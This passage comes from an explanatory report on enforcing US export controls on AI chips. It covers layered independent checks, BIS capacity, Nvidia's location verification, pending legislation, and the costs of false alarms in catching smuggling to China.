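Together, the two checks catch 72 percent of the smugglers' 20 orders. If insiders get five of those orders past both checks, the checks catch only 72 percent of the other 15, which is 10.8 orders, or 54 percent of all 20.

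Making the same checks stricter cannot catch those five orders. Even if the paper check and the inspection never missed any others, they would catch only 15 of the 20, or 75 percent. Stricter checks also make more work for inspectors. If the paper check caught 95 percent of those 15 orders but flagged a quarter of the honest ones, inspectors would have to make 148 more visits to catch, on average, 0.6 more smugglers' orders.

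A third check that the insiders cannot influence does much better. Suppose customs officers or an electricity company look at all 1,000 orders and spot only half of the smugglers' orders that the other checks missed. That adds 4.6 to the 10.8 already caught, bringing the total to 15.4, or 77 percent, which is more than perfecting the two checks that insiders can get round would catch. The third check will also produce false positives of its own, about ten if it wrongly flags one honest order in 100.

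Checks are independent when one person's lie cannot defeat several of them at once. Two site visits are not independent if the same sales office arranges both. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for treaties for the same reason.

### What American enforcers can check

Suppliers do the substantive checks on paperwork, using BIS guidance on warning signs, or "red flags". In May 2025 BIS told exporters to be wary of customers that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and of data centres that could not show they had enough power and cooling. The question about power is more useful, because an honest answer to it would have stopped the Taiwanese order. Being a new customer is weak evidence of smuggling, because many cloud companies bought their first AI chips after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

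According to Jones Day, the remote-access rule also requires suppliers to tell buyers when serving Chinese customers would need a licence. A buyer who has received that notice will find it harder to claim ignorance.

BIS has few people to follow up the warnings. In July 2026 its head told a House committee that enforcement officials were "overburdened, with more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler, 2026). Their annual budget was $122 million. Prosecutors say that servers worth more than four times that amount went to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme.

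Kessler asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement in 2027, which would raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The request for all of BIS was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. It included 290 more agents and 38 engineers to assess licence applications and testify. Congress may well approve less. For 2026 the administration requested $303 million, as Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported, but BIS got $68 million less.

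Officers stationed abroad carry out many of the end-use checks, but their number is unclear. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas. A year later, he testified that it had 25 enforcement officials abroad. In November 2026, The Atlantic reported that about a dozen of fewer than 200 agents were overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Kessler's 25 may include vacant posts or staff who are not agents.

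If 25 officers split the 116 flagged orders in the example, each officer would make about five visits. That would be manageable if they only had to check AI chips, but BIS also controls aircraft parts, machine tools and much else.

RedState, a conservative news site, also repeats The Atlantic's report that BIS agents had been guarding the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, three or four at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. The loss of experienced staff probably matters more than these assignments. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including specialists in chips and enforcement. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

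BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). But much of the recent money came from a few settlements with large companies. The biggest was $252 million from Applied Materials, over chipmaking machines. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how many smugglers BIS is finding.

### Nvidia's own checks and their critics

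Because there are so few government inspectors, suppliers do much of the checking. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced stricter checks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists the main ones. Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software. It will continue to visit customers after delivery, and a new team will assess the national security risks of its products and customers.

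Nvidia can act faster than a government because it can stop selling without having to prove anything. It cut off Megaspeed 17 months before BIS blacklisted the company. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who ignore the new requirements.

Members of Congress doubt that Nvidia's earlier checks were serious. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Representative Brian Mast, who said after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel that the company probably had "controls like a video game chip making company". Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, although the general counsel had put Megaspeed, a major customer, on the no-sale list five months earlier. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen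 Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang could not remember when he learned of the listing. Either the warning had not reached him by November, or he knew of it and left out something important.

Huang's defence is that the smuggling happens several sales away, at "our customers' customers' customer". This fairly describes the Hsu case, in which Nvidia's chips passed through Lenovo first, but it is much less convincing for Megaspeed, whose business Nvidia knew well.

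Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The worked example suggests a narrower answer, that Nvidia's checks are useful but count as one check, however many it adds, if the same managers can overrule them all.

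### How location verification works

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on each server to collect data about the chips and send it to a service that Nvidia runs. For the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, the software can also confirm a chip's identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Older chips such as the H100 and H200 can use the program, but it can't confirm their identity this way.

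EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system judges location partly by how long messages take to travel. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur messages a server and gets a reply 20 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 10 milliseconds going each way, so the server is no more than 2,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A slow connection can make a server look farther away than it is, but it cannot look nearer, because nothing can make the signal travel faster.

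Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait, and it cannot identify a building.

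A chip's location does not show who is using it. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, their location data would not change, so tracking location helps against smugglers but not against unlicensed rentals.

The software also covers a small share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 chips with the software. The company shipped at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024, so 100,000 is less than 7 percent of one year's sales of one model. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will take effect.

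A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reports, so missing reports would often be the first sign of smuggling. If 500 chips stop reporting, they may be on their way to China, but they may also be in storage, under repair or behind a broken network link. Someone still has to check in person, so the software's main value is in helping a small number of inspectors decide where to go.

### The Chip Security Act

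The Chip Security Act would require some form of monitoring for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Scott gave the last consent needed to include it in the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law at that point, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

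The committee's version of the act did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive parts of the law to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could choose location signals or accept audits of the chips at the buyer's site instead.

Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. A customer who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with dummy servers. The objection is sound, but the wording does not forbid surprise visits, so the department could require them in its own rules. The department would have up to a year to require the monitoring.

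Industry and lawmakers have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November supports Foster's claim, at least for customers who cooperate. It is still unknown how well the method works against customers who want to defeat it.

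Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Because this system would control chips and not just monitor them, a mistake could shut down a law-abiding operator's data centre instead of prompting an inspection.

### Informants and software that recognises AI training

An informant can know things that instruments can't measure, such as whether a salesman knew where the servers were going. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants part of the fines that result from their reports. It had passed the Senate but still needed the House's approval when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* was published. The bill would ban employers from punishing staff who lawfully report violations. It would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update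 the informant every 30 days.

Those deadlines would add pressure on investigators who already have too many leads. Rewards will also attract mistaken reports and some malicious ones from business rivals or resentful former employees. BIS can sort them by asking for details it can check, such as a serial number or a delivery date. Without more staff, however, a reward scheme could add more to the backlog than to the number of cases solved.

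Workload classification programs use measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are to judge whether a job is AI training. Ansari reports that such programs have reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. No one has systematically tested them against users who do, and accuracy falls when a training run is spread over several providers.

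Even a program that is 95 percent accurate can produce mostly false alarms when AI training is rare. Suppose a research computing centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the program correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It will flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Most AI training is also legal, so inspectors can use the flags to decide which jobs to ask about, but not to determine whether a job breaks a rule.

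### What false alarms cost

The most immediate cost is lost or delayed trade. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He has a commercial interest in easy rules, but he also said he would welcome the checks if they got products to the right people.

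Unclear rules cause more trouble for honest companies than for smugglers, because honest companies are trying to obey them. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging with industry less. A company that cannot get an answer about a customer may turn the customer away. Such refusals never appear in enforcement statistics, so officials can easily underestimate them.

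Suspicion based on nationality also does harm. Suppliers have to check whether a customer has its headquarters or parent company in China, because the American rules apply to such companies. That legal test is different from suspecting people because of their ancestry, which has recently caused harm in the United States. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly hiding links to China. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. In February 2022 the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the programme behind such cases, after civil rights groups and academics complained that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin.

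Ancestry is also a very poor test. More than five million people of Chinese descent live in the United States, and prosecutors have charged only a tiny number of them over AI chips, so nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent. It would also miss defendants such as Brian Raymond of Alabama, whom prosecutors accuse of supplying chips to Janford.

Researchers would bear much of the burden if governments monitored training itself. University groups run many unusual jobs, share computers across borders and often cannot say in advance what an experiment will need. If every unusual job prompted questions, some groups would avoid such work or stop collaborating with foreign colleagues. Baker and colleagues would verify only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would exclude nearly all academic research. The draft treaty would cover more of it, because its threshold is 10²² FLOP,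 which 100 H100s reach in about three days.

Countries that chips pass through may resent being treated as suspects. Rudometkin worries about "vilifying an entire region". Washington has reasons for singling out Southeast Asia. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that the region had long been a hub for moving chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers. He found Brazil's inclusion harder to explain.

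The resentment matters because the evidence is in those countries, and a government that feels unfairly accused may do less to enforce the controls. Malaysian officials can inspect a warehouse in Johor, and Singapore's police can question a company director, but American agents need permission to do either. Malaysia has been doing some of the enforcement since July 2025 by requiring a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

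### Weighing false alarms against missed diversions

Suppose each of the 1,000 orders in the illustrative example is for 100 servers with B200s, at about $326,000 a server, or $32.6 million an order. If the servers lose their value evenly over five years, a month's delay costs the customer about $540,000, and delaying all 98 falsely flagged orders costs about $53 million. The five honest customers who fail the inspection together lose orders worth about $160 million, though the seller can probably find other buyers.

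The two checks stop about 14 diversions, totaling around 11,500 chips worth $470 million. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the EU's threshold. Whether stopping them justifies the cost of the checks depends on how much harm the chips would do in China, and there is no agreed monetary value for that harm.

An enforcer can use the error rates to decide how certain to be before acting. If suppliers refused every order that failed the paper check, they would turn away 98 honest customers to stop 18 smugglers. Those refusals are justified only if a diversion does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Among customers still under suspicion after the inspection, there is one honest customer for every three smugglers, so refusal is justified even if a diversion does only about a third as much harm. Suppliers should therefore respond to a suspicious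 document with a question or a visit, and should normally wait for the result before refusing the order.

Enforcers have reason to delay an order briefly while inspectors check it. A supplier can still release a delayed order next month, but chips that have reached Shenzhen probably can't be recovered. The delays also need deadlines, so that a lack of staff does not turn every delay into a refusal.

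The right balance also depends on the adversary. A missed shipment of 400 older chips adds little to what China already has, but missing a covert facility could defeat the purpose of a treaty. Inspectors looking for such a facility should therefore accept many more fruitless visits, but be slower to accuse, because a false accusation could end the treaty.
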